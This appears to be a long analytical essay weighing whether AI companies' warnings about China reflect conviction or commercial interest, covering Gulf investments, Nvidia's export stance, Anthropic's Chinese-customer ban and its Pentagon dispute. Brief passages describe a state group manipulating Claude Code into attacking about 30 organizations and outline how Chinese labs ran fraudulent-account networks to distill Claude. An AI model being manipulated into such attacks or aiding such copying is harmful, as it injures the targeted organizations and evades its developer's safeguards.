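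OpenAI's partnership with G42 began in October 2023, before G42 announced that it had sold its Chinese investments. OpenAI didn't insist on a completed break with China before it started working with the company, though one could argue that American partners persuaded G42 to make that break.

OpenAI's security policy also mainly protects OpenAI. It covers theft, insiders and dangerous capabilities, but none of its commitments limits what a partner government may do to its own citizens. OpenAI has separate rules on how customers may use its models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said of the programme at a conference in May 2025, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." That is less reassuring in Abu Dhabi, where a ruling family decides how the technology is used, than it would be in a democracy. The uses announced so far are routine, such as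 food permits, and are not evidence of abuse.

The harshest criticism of Anthropic on this subject is *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026), which compares the company's May 2026 paper on China with its list of shareholders. In the paper, Anthropic warned of an era of "authoritarian AI" and described how the Chinese Communist Party censors speech and represses dissidents, but it didn't mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company.

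Biddle's objection is stronger than the possible reply that the paper was about the contest between the United States and China, and that a minority shareholder with no control over Anthropic was irrelevant. Amodei had told his staff that enriching dictators was a real downside, so he evidently thought it relevant to the company's principles. A sentence admitting this would have been easy to add and would have let readers judge for themselves. Leaving it out doesn't show that the warning about China was insincere, but it suggests that Anthropic was more candid with its employees than with the public.

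### Which principle survived?

This record could mean that the companies believed in democracy and compromised, that they cared all along about staying aligned with Washington, or that they hold principles but set them aside when they need capital.

The explanation that company leaders believe in democracy but compromised on it fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. People who compromise a principle usually know it, and Amodei said he was doing so. He described the drawbacks, called the rulers dictators and set a limit on what Anthropic would accept. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money is weaker evidence, partly because the company gave up so little by refusing and partly because its stated reason was national security rather than democracy.

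OpenAI has presented the UAE deal as an application of its principle, which it can do because the meaning of "democratic AI" is flexible. In 2024 Altman proposed a coalition of democracies, but in its security policy OpenAI says that it wants a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". On that definition AI is democratic because of who builds it, even if the customer is a monarchy. OpenAI was already moving that way in March 2025, when Lehane counted any country that preferred to build on democratic AI as part of the market. That was two months before Stargate UAE but well over a year after the partnership with G42, so OpenAI had a commercial interest in the UAE before it offered this explanation.

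OpenAI developed Stargate UAE "in close coordination with the U.S. government", announced it a week after Trump's visit, and thanked him for making it possible. The programme also includes a commitment to work with the American government. This is what one would expect if "democratic" meant roughly "on America's side". OpenAI's 2023 partnership with G42 fits that reading less well, because officials in Washington were suspicious of G42 at the time. OpenAI seems to have wanted the business first and obtained the government's support later.

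Alignment with whoever governs in Washington doesn't explain Anthropic's position well. Amodei attacked the administration's decision to sell H200 chips to China. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which also suggests that the company was not going along with the government.

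But one version of this reading fits Amodei rather well. He may care about American power without caring much for the current administration. His January 2025 essay was chiefly about preventing China from taking a commanding military lead, which neither Qatar nor the UAE could take. His coalition was also supposed to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it, and $20 billion is a share of those benefits. If this is what he believes, the Gulf investments are consistent with his fear of China but contradict the more general language about democracy and dictatorship in which he and Anthropic have often expressed it.

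The only Gulf money that Anthropic is known to have turned away was Saudi, and it would have gone to FTX's creditors. Anthropic sought money for itself from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei gave the need for capital as the reason, so this explanation doesn't require guessing at hidden motives. Anthropic seems to have relaxed its objection to enriching autocrats but not, so far, its objection to letting them host the chips.

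It is less clear than it was in 2025 that Anthropic needs the Gulf's money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that by October the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. According to Zinner, it then expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so other buyers would presumably have taken the ones that went to MGX.

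A company that had accepted Gulf money only out of necessity might have stopped at that point. In Anthropic's defense, it would be odd to exclude an existing shareholder from a public offering, and anyone can buy the shares afterwards. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash on hand and the new money combined. But a lab whose plans grow as fast as its bank balance can always say it needs more capital, so necessity does little to limit whose money it accepts.

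OpenAI's need for capital explains a lot too. Altman was looking for Emirati money before he wrote about democratic AI, MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly, and the UAE agreed to pay for data centres in America as part of the Stargate deal. The deal also gave OpenAI a national customer and a site from which it could serve much of Asia, Africa and the Middle East. For these commercial reasons, it would have made sense even to a company with no view of China.

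xAI has taken money from MGX and planned a data centre with Humain, so it is at least as close to Gulf rulers as OpenAI. It has said much less about democracy, however, and it can't easily break a principle it never made much use of. Judging only by contradictions would reward the company that promised least.

On this evidence, Anthropic seems to have a real principle, though a narrower one than its public language suggests, and it has privately admitted compromising that principle for money. OpenAI's principle seems to have been loose enough to allow the deals it wanted. The judgement about OpenAI is less certain, because nobody has leaked a message in which Altman explains the UAE deals to his staff, and he may have agonized as much as Amodei did.

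A harder test for both companies would be having to choose between the money and the principle. For Anthropic, this would be a large Gulf investment that depended on building a data centre there. For OpenAI, it would be turning down a lucrative autocratic partner that Washington approved of. Neither has happened in public.

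## Do companies' positions on China follow their business models?

If the warnings about China mostly serve commercial interests, companies that sell different things should want different policies. A chip seller should disagree with a chip buyer, and a lab that charges for its models should disagree with one that gives them away. If the warnings mostly express leaders' strategic beliefs, a company's position should depend more on who runs it than on what it sells.

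Every large company has several interests, and anyone who already knows its position on China can usually find one that fits. The fairest way to make the comparison is to predict a company's position from what it sells and buys, and only then look at what its leaders have said.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It has lost almost all of its Chinese market for data-centre chips. In the quarter to April 2025 it sold China $4.6 billion of them, about a tenth of its total revenue, and a year later it sold none. Washington has licensed small shipments of the H200 since February 2026, but the company's latest forecast still assumes no revenue from Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue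 $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If China bought a tenth of Nvidia's output today, those sales would be worth nearly $12 billion a quarter.

A company in that position should oppose export controls, and Nvidia does. In his most quoted remark on the subject, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's easier access to energy. He also complained that American states might produce 50 new sets of rules, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Late the same day he softened the remark, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO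 Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*.

Huang's two statements differ on who will win, but both support selling more chips. If export restrictions are helping China win, Washington should drop them. If China is barely behind and the contest is for developers, Washington should let Nvidia sell to developers everywhere, including in China. So we can infer little from the softer statement about whether he changed his mind.

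There is a respectable strategic argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China. Chinese developers who can't buy them will write their software for Huawei's chips instead, and developers in other countries may eventually follow. Someone with no shares in Nvidia could worry about that, but it is also the outcome that would hurt Nvidia most. Huang's warning is unusual because he fears China's progress and also wants to sell China chips that would speed it up.

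### Anthropic's accusation of distillation

Anthropic sells access to closed models, which customers can use but not download. Chinese labs release cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips and sells none. It therefore has a commercial reason to support chip controls, complain about distillation and oppose Chinese open-weight models.

In February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it described how the labs got around this:

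1. A reseller runs a large network of accounts and replaces any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.
2. A lab uses the accounts to send Claude tens of thousands of similar prompts about one skill, such as writing code.
3. The lab trains its own model on the answers, or has Claude generate tasks for its model to practise on.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses and account data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust.

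Anthropic objected on security grounds, arguing that copied models probably lose the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. It also argued that Chinese labs could pass the models' abilities to the army or the security services, and that if the labs released the models as open weights, no government could recall them.

Anthropic has an equally clear commercial reason to object. It says the labs targeted the abilities that most distinguish Claude from its rivals, and that distillation gave them those abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Any company would object to that, whatever it thought of the Chinese Communist Party.

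One detail fits the security argument better. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own model to steer users away from such subjects. That takes no customers from Anthropic, so a company interested only in lost sales had less reason to mention it. But the detail also appeals to policymakers in Washington, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three labs there, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

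Anthropic also used the accusation as a new defence of export controls. In January 2025 Amodei had explained DeepSeek's cheap model mainly by the falling cost of AI everywhere. Anthropic now argued that rapid Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on copying, so it didn't show that the controls had failed. Both explanations can be true, but each left the argument for controls intact after a Chinese success. It would help to know what kind of success would weaken that argument. Presumably it would be weaker if a Chinese lab matched the best American models with few chips and no copying.

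Anthropic conceded that distillation is a legitimate method when labs use it on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the distillation accusation in a long-running dispute about the line between fraud and standard practice. American labs are in a weak position in that dispute because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. They can reply that using fake accounts and breaking contracts is different from reading public web pages, and legally they may be right.

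### The companies with more than one business

Like Anthropic, OpenAI sells closed models, doesn't offer them in China and competes with cheap Chinese models, so it should want chip controls just as much. It has asked Washington to keep them, but its leaders put more emphasis on building data centres and exporting American AI, as in its 2025 submission to the White House. Exports benefit OpenAI commercially, while The Next Web points out that Anthropic gains when being careful and hard to copy is an advantage. These interests explain some of the difference, but both companies would like foreign customers and models that are hard to copy.

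Google earns most of its money from advertising, but it also rents out computing power and sells its Gemini models. It designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Google complained that the Biden administration's export rules put disproportionate burdens on American cloud companies. That complaint fits its interest in selling computing power abroad. Demis Hassabis's proposal of July 2026 is harder to explain by Google's commercial interests. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he wanted the industry to pay for a federally supervised body that would test frontier models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. Google could easily afford the tests, but its own models would also have to pass them.

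Microsoft has little to lose in China. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that the country provided about 1.5 per cent of the company's revenue. In February 2025, Smith argued that Biden's limits on chip exports to countries such as India and the UAE would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft builds data centres in such countries, so the warning about China served its commercial interests.

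Meta earns money from China even though China blocks Facebook and Instagram, because Chinese companies buy advertisements on them to reach foreign shoppers. Meta's annual report put its revenue from China at just over $18 billion in 2024, about 11 per cent of the total. Despite this revenue, Meta funds the American Edge Project, which has run advertisements about the race with China. The two may not conflict. Meta would lose Chinese advertisers in a trade war, but probably not by warning about Chinese AI, and such warnings may bring lighter regulation at home. Meta has also released open-weight models, and in 2024 Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them.

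Elon Musk has the most at stake in China. Tesla builds cars in Shanghai, and China supplied more than a fifth of its revenue in 2024. His AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, competes with Chinese labs and would gain from controls, but it is tiny compared with Tesla's Chinese business. If he followed his commercial interest, he would say little against China, and he has warned about it in public much less than Altman or Amodei has.

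### Who signed the open-weights letter?

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot, reached frontier-level performance in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the Trump administration was then said to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, on 24 July, a group of companies urged Washington in a published letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

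Reports disagree about whether OpenAI signed the letter because it exists in more than one version. Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had not signed, while TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* and Axios reported that it had. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Within about a day there were 32, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) named OpenAI as one of them. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

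OpenAI did sign, but slightly late, after commentators had already explained its absence. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. That was a sensible explanation, but OpenAI signed almost at once and Google soon followed. A theory of commercial motive that could explain both OpenAI's absence on Friday and its signature on Saturday would be too flexible to explain much.

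The first signatories' positions fit their businesses better. Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, and by November it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models. Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computing power, and start-ups get models they don't have to train. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organized the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent restrictions justified by safety.

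The letter never mentions China. That is odd, because it is about American leadership in AI, it was written when Washington was worrying about a Chinese model, and the leaders of the companies that signed it had often raised the subject. The most likely reason is that China was an awkward argument this time. Some of the best open models were Chinese, and naming the rival would have reminded officials why they wanted restrictions. The signatories kept the patriotic part of the argument and left out the threat. It is hard to see why people guided mainly by fear of China would do that, though Huang and others seem sincerely to think that open American models are the best answer to the threat.

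OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, which opposes restrictions on open models in general and takes no position on Chinese ones. OpenAI also had two open-weight models of its own. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that Altman had already said he wanted America to win in both open and proprietary models, and that Musk gave the letter his "full support". The signatories defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that unlawful copying was a real concern, so a lab could sign and still complain about DeepSeek.

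Three days after the letter came out, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation. But he did not support a blanket ban on open-weight models, Axios reports. That ban would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market, so on this point he asked for less than would have benefited his company. His restraint could still have been self-interested if he thought a ban would fail or that asking for one would look greedy.

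### Predicted and actual positions

The predictions in this table use only what each company sells and buys. The judgements of fit are rough.

| Company | What its business predicts | What its leaders have asked for or said | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loose export rules and plenty of open models | Both | Close |
| Anthropic | Tight chip controls, action on distillation, a ban on Chinese open models | The first two, but no blanket ban | Fairly close |
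| OpenAI | The same as Anthropic, plus help with data centres and exports | Mostly data centres and exports; signed the open-weights letter | Partial |
| Google | Easy cloud exports, few open competitors | Lighter export rules for cloud companies; signed the letter; proposed testing that would bind Google too | Partial |
| Microsoft | Freedom to build abroad and to host anyone's models | Both | Close |
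| Meta | Support for open models, quiet about China | Support for open models, but it funds warnings about China | Partial |
| Musk's companies | Quiet about China | Mostly quiet; SpaceX signed the letter | Close |

Companies' positions match their business interests most closely on chips. Nvidia, which sells them, wants to export them to China, while the labs that only buy them are happy to keep them from China. Business interests are less useful for explaining why companies with similar products differ. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all benefit if Chinese labs ran short of chips, yet only Anthropic has made restricting China's supply its main cause. It has kept campaigning against Nvidia's exports even though Nvidia supplies it with chips and has invested in it. Something other than the product must explain this, and Amodei's beliefs are an obvious candidate. Another is that Anthropic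 has built its reputation on caution and so has more to gain from looking consistent.

Seven companies are far too few to measure the relationship, and someone else could fill in the second column with different predictions. For instance, one could reasonably predict that Google would want more open-weight models, since it also rents out the computers that run them. Its signature would then fit the theory.

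### Wright's test with ChatGPT

Robert Wright tried to compare the companies without relying on an observer's judgement. He suspected that AI companies played up China as a lobbying tactic, and reasoned that if so, those that stressed China most should also ask for the most support. Wright (2025) explains in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* that his team gave ChatGPT the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent to the White House that spring. The team asked it to rank the companies by how much they emphasised beating China, and separately by how much they appealed for support through subsidies or loose regulation.

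OpenAI came first on both lists. According to ChatGPT, OpenAI had organized much of the document around rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party and had asked for both lighter rules and large-scale government support. Wright admitted that the second-place results might seem to undermine his hypothesis. His admission suggests that Google and Anthropic ranked in a different order on the two lists. He took the second-place results as support for his existing view that Amodei's hostility to China is more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's.

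The result is weaker than it sounds. With three companies, two unrelated rankings would put the same company first one time in three, and would match completely one time in six. It also isn't clear what would have counted against Wright if a perfect match would have confirmed the hypothesis and a mismatch confirmed a subtler version of it.

ChatGPT also made both judgements from the same documents, so its impression of OpenAI on one question could have influenced its answer to the other. The two questions overlap too, so a single sentence in which OpenAI argued that state laws would help China could raise its rank on both lists. The rankings do make favouritism towards OpenAI an unlikely explanation.

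Wright's definition of government help matters more. He counted subsidies and loose regulation but not export controls, the favour from which Anthropic stands to gain most. He therefore found Anthropic comparatively disinterested without considering its main commercial request. Adding chip controls to the second list might have moved the company up, which would have supported Wright's original hypothesis and weakened his distinction between Amodei and Altman.

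A better test wouldn't be hard to run. Several people or models could score a large sample of the replies to the White House with the senders' names removed. One group could rate the emphasis on China, and another could rate the requests, including requests to restrain competitors. Wright's test was quick and clever, and he called it preliminary. It supports the observation that OpenAI emphasized China heavily in one document that asked for a great deal.

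### Beliefs can also shape a business

A match between a company's interests and its position doesn't show which came first. Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons. If that is true, Amodei's beliefs are part of why Anthropic has no Chinese revenue to protect. Likewise, founders who think powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands will probably keep their models closed, and then cheap open-weight models become a commercial threat. By 2026 you could predict their opinions very well from their business, even though the opinions came first.

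This defence is stronger for Anthropic's views on safety than for its views on China. Concern about safety was a large part of why its founders left OpenAI. There is less evidence that they were already worried about China. Amodei worked at the Californian AI lab of Baidu, a Chinese search company, in 2014 and 2015, so if he held his present view then, it didn't stop him from taking the job. But both China and AI changed a great deal over the next ten years, and he may have changed his mind for good reasons.

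Nvidia's business clearly came before Huang's position on China. He helped found the company 33 years ago, long before anyone argued about selling AI chips to China, and he told a Senate committee that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough "until recently" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His case for selling to China therefore looks more like a view that grew out of the business than a belief that shaped it, though he may hold it sincerely.

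The best evidence would come from companies whose interests changed. Musk's private email about Chinese theft dates from July 2017. Tesla agreed to build its Shanghai plant a year later, and he has rarely said anything similar in public since. That would make sense if the plant gave him a reason to keep quiet. But the email was private, and he may have kept saying the same things in private. Tesla was also already talking to Shanghai in 2017.

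Nvidia's interests have changed in the other direction, because it no longer expects to earn much in China, and Huang's statement to the Senate on 3 December 2026 was accordingly mild. He said that America must win the AI competition, that it should get the most advanced chips first, and that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. He didn't ask for looser controls. But he also had other reasons to be careful. Nvidia had dismissed him in November after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of passing chips to China, and had reinstated him 11 days later. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that the board consulted senior American officials before reinstating him. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

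At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of spending years raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He may have changed his mind about China, given up on a lost market, or tried to get through the hearing. But the principle he put first, that the world should build its AI on American technology, is also the policy that would sell the most Nvidia chips.

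## Has any lab given up money or favour for its view of China?

Most of the policies that AI companies have defended by citing China would also make them money, so accepting a loss because of their views on China would be better evidence of what their leaders believe. Anthropic says it has accepted such a loss and has given a figure for it.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies used to buy it through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic ended this on 4 September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses to serve any organization more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer Claude. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority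 Chinese-owned groups*.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* its ban on sales to Chinese firms would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. In February 2026, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company, and it isn't clear whether either refers to a single year's sales.

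The table assumes that they do, and uses three values for the loss. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August, so it was growing by roughly $500 million a month. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, nearly 37 times the August figure.

| Assumed loss per year | Share of run-rate revenue | Time Anthropic needed to grow by as much | Value at the investors' price |
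|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4% | 12 days | $7 billion |
| $300 million | 6% | 18 days | $11 billion |
| $500 million | 10% | 1 month | $18 billion |

A loss of this size is substantial, but a company growing that fast can absorb it. The values in the last column are probably too high, because investors would presumably pay less for Chinese sales that a new law could suddenly end. Anthropic also announced the ban two days after announcing the funding round, when the price was already settled.

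Anthropic may have given up even less than that. Some of the customers, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, were also competitors that build their own models. Anthropic said in its notice that Chinese companies could use Claude for distillation and to compete with American firms. A customer that uses Claude to train a cheaper rival may cost Anthropic more than it pays. Some of the other customers probably came back through resellers like those Anthropic described the following February.

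The government might also have blocked these sales eventually. Later that September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, though it suspended the rule in November. The rule would have covered at most some of the customers Anthropic turned away, but it suggests that officials were leaning towards tighter restrictions.

The breadth of the ban is harder to explain as self-interest. If Anthropic had only wanted to stop copying, it could have refused AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned game studios and shops. It refused them all, saying that Chinese law can compel any company to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. But a narrower ban would have been harder to enforce, because a game studio can pass Claude's answers on to anyone.

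The ban is therefore a costly signal, but the loss was modest and brought some return. A reader who thought conviction and pretence equally likely might reasonably raise the probability of conviction to 60 or 65 per cent. The ban is much weaker evidence against motivated belief, because a leader who had talked himself into fearing China would also accept a loss of about 5 per cent, and would have sincere reasons for refusing a loss of 50 per cent.

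### What Anthropic told Congress about the ban

Three months later Anthropic presented the ban to a Senate subcommittee as proof of good faith. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, said in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), a written statement dated 2 December, that the company had put the national interest "ahead of our near-term profit interest" and that, to its knowledge, no other frontier lab had gone as far. The Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) had already reported that one commentator called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

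Chhabra then asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the whole industry. Such a restriction would help Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI and Google would have to turn away the same customers and could no longer take those sales from it. But someone sincerely worried about China would also ask for it, because if Alibaba can switch from Claude to a rival American model, Anthropic gives up the revenue with almost no effect on China.

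Other parts of the statement were more clearly good for business. Chhabra wanted allied countries to adopt voluntary standards for "trusted AI", and expected them to then prefer American models. He also wanted the armed forces to have a competitive market of AI suppliers.

Chhabra had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, yet he told the senators that the Biden administration had acted too slowly to protect America's lead, and he praised both Trump administrations. This may be his honest judgement of a government he knew well, but it was also what the people in power wanted to hear.

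Chhabra did volunteer one embarrassing fact to the senators. A Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organizations, and the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. But Anthropic had already published this, and it supported everything else he was asking for, so the testimony should hardly change anyone's estimate of the company's sincerity. It mainly shows that the ban gave Anthropic something to boast about in Washington.

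### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI had already turned away Chinese users. ChatGPT isn't available in China (Dawn, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025), but Chinese developers were using OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI warned them in June 2024 that it would block their access, and did so in July.

The block probably cost OpenAI less than the ban cost Anthropic. OpenAI was enforcing rules it already had, it named no lost revenue, and it didn't refuse Chinese-owned companies in Singapore or London. Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's models, also kept offering them to eligible customers in China through its cloud service. So some Chinese customers could still legally buy the same technology, and OpenAI could still earn something from them.

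OpenAI gave no grand reason for the block either, and Altman did not present it as a sacrifice. The timing is consistent with Altman's article about democratic AI, published the same month, but OpenAI could just as easily have wanted to prevent copying or avoid trouble with regulators. On its own, the block might raise a reader's confidence that Altman believes his warnings about China from 50 per cent to 52.

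### Opposing chip sales

Anthropic could have lost the goodwill of its supplier Nvidia and of the American government by campaigning against chip sales to China. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two weeks later Chhabra urged the senators to resist exports of H200-class chips "manufactured by any company". He said relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. When the administration moved to allow H200 exports anyway, Amodei publicly attacked the decision.

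Amodei did not change his position to suit his new investor. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called for a ban on Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. He also said he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead of China and was only now talking about it. We can't verify from the interview how long he had held that view. But he kept expressing it after it became awkward, which he would have been less likely to do if he were pretending.

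Nvidia could have hurt Anthropic by putting it at the back of the queue for scarce chips, but Anthropic was better protected than most labs because it also used Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, both of which Amodei mentioned to ChinaTalk. Nvidia's investment gave Amodei a reason to avoid offending the company, but also reasons to worry less about retaliation. Nvidia invested even though he had spent most of the year arguing against its exports, so he had reason to think it would tolerate more of the same, and as a shareholder it would lose money by damaging Anthropic.

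Anthropic took a bigger risk with the government, which awards contracts and permits, because Amodei was attacking a decision the president had made. Officials did turn against Anthropic a few weeks later, but the dispute was over the military's use of Claude, and there is no public evidence that the chip campaign caused it. It is easier to see how Anthropic benefits from holding back Chinese competitors.

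Anthropic took a risk with the chip campaign but has no known loss from it. That alone might justify raising one's confidence that its leaders believe their warnings from 50 per cent to between 55 and 60. The ban and the chip campaign should not be multiplied together as independent evidence, because a commercial strategy of being known as the lab with principles would explain both. Somebody who reached 65 per cent after the ban should probably stay below 70 after the chip campaign.

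### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive stand has been over its own government's use of Claude. Under its Pentagon contract, Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic often talks about national security. If it did so only to win contracts, it would probably have given in when a contract depended on it.

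The dispute intensified after American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked the software company Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. Both accounts can be true, because the executive may have asked about the raid without objecting to it.

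The demand for "lawful" use was less reassuring than it sounds, because the military may buy and analyse commercial data about Americans even though it may not spy on them. The Pentagon said it wanted to do this with data that included people's locations and web activity, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.

On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused. His statement lists the Pentagon's threats to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply chain risk and use emergency powers to force the company to comply, so he knew what he was risking. He may have hoped that officials were bluffing, since he pointed out that they were calling Claude both a danger and a necessity. But the next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the supply chain risk designation.

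The contract was a small loss. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $14 billion by then, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been less than 1.5 per cent of that. The label did more damage. Defence technology companies began dropping Claude (McNamee, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*), and Anthropic later said it had lost billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

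That last figure needs some caution, because Anthropic was suing and had every reason to describe the harm as large. In March, when the company needed to calm its customers, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. But Hegseth had told military contractors to do no business with Anthropic at all. That went much further than the official letter and may have frightened off customers the letter didn't cover.

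The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, but the lawsuits continue. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

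In October Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

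This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic talks about security only to get contracts. Amodei said the two limits had not yet held up any military use of Claude, so dropping them would have changed little at first and saved the company a great deal. Someone who thought the contracts-only explanation had a 50 per cent chance of being true might now give it 20 per cent.

It shouldn't fall to zero, because the refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend, and many of Anthropic's researchers might have left if it had given in. Amodei also kept appealing to security to save the relationship. He opened his refusal with the need to defeat "our autocratic adversaries" and cited Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers as proof of loyalty. A week later he offered the military Claude at nominal cost until it could find a replacement.

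However, the dispute is very weak evidence of whether Amodei fears China. Neither limit had anything to do with China, and a person who thought a Chinese victory was the worst possible outcome might well have dropped both so that the army could keep using Claude. The dispute does support his claim to care about democracy at home, though his objections were narrow. He accepted AI for foreign intelligence and offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable.

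OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic, and OpenAI's models replaced Claude. Altman said the agreement included the same two principles, on surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. But Amodei had written the day before that the Pentagon would sign only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so OpenAI had presumably agreed to let the law set the limits, at least in part.

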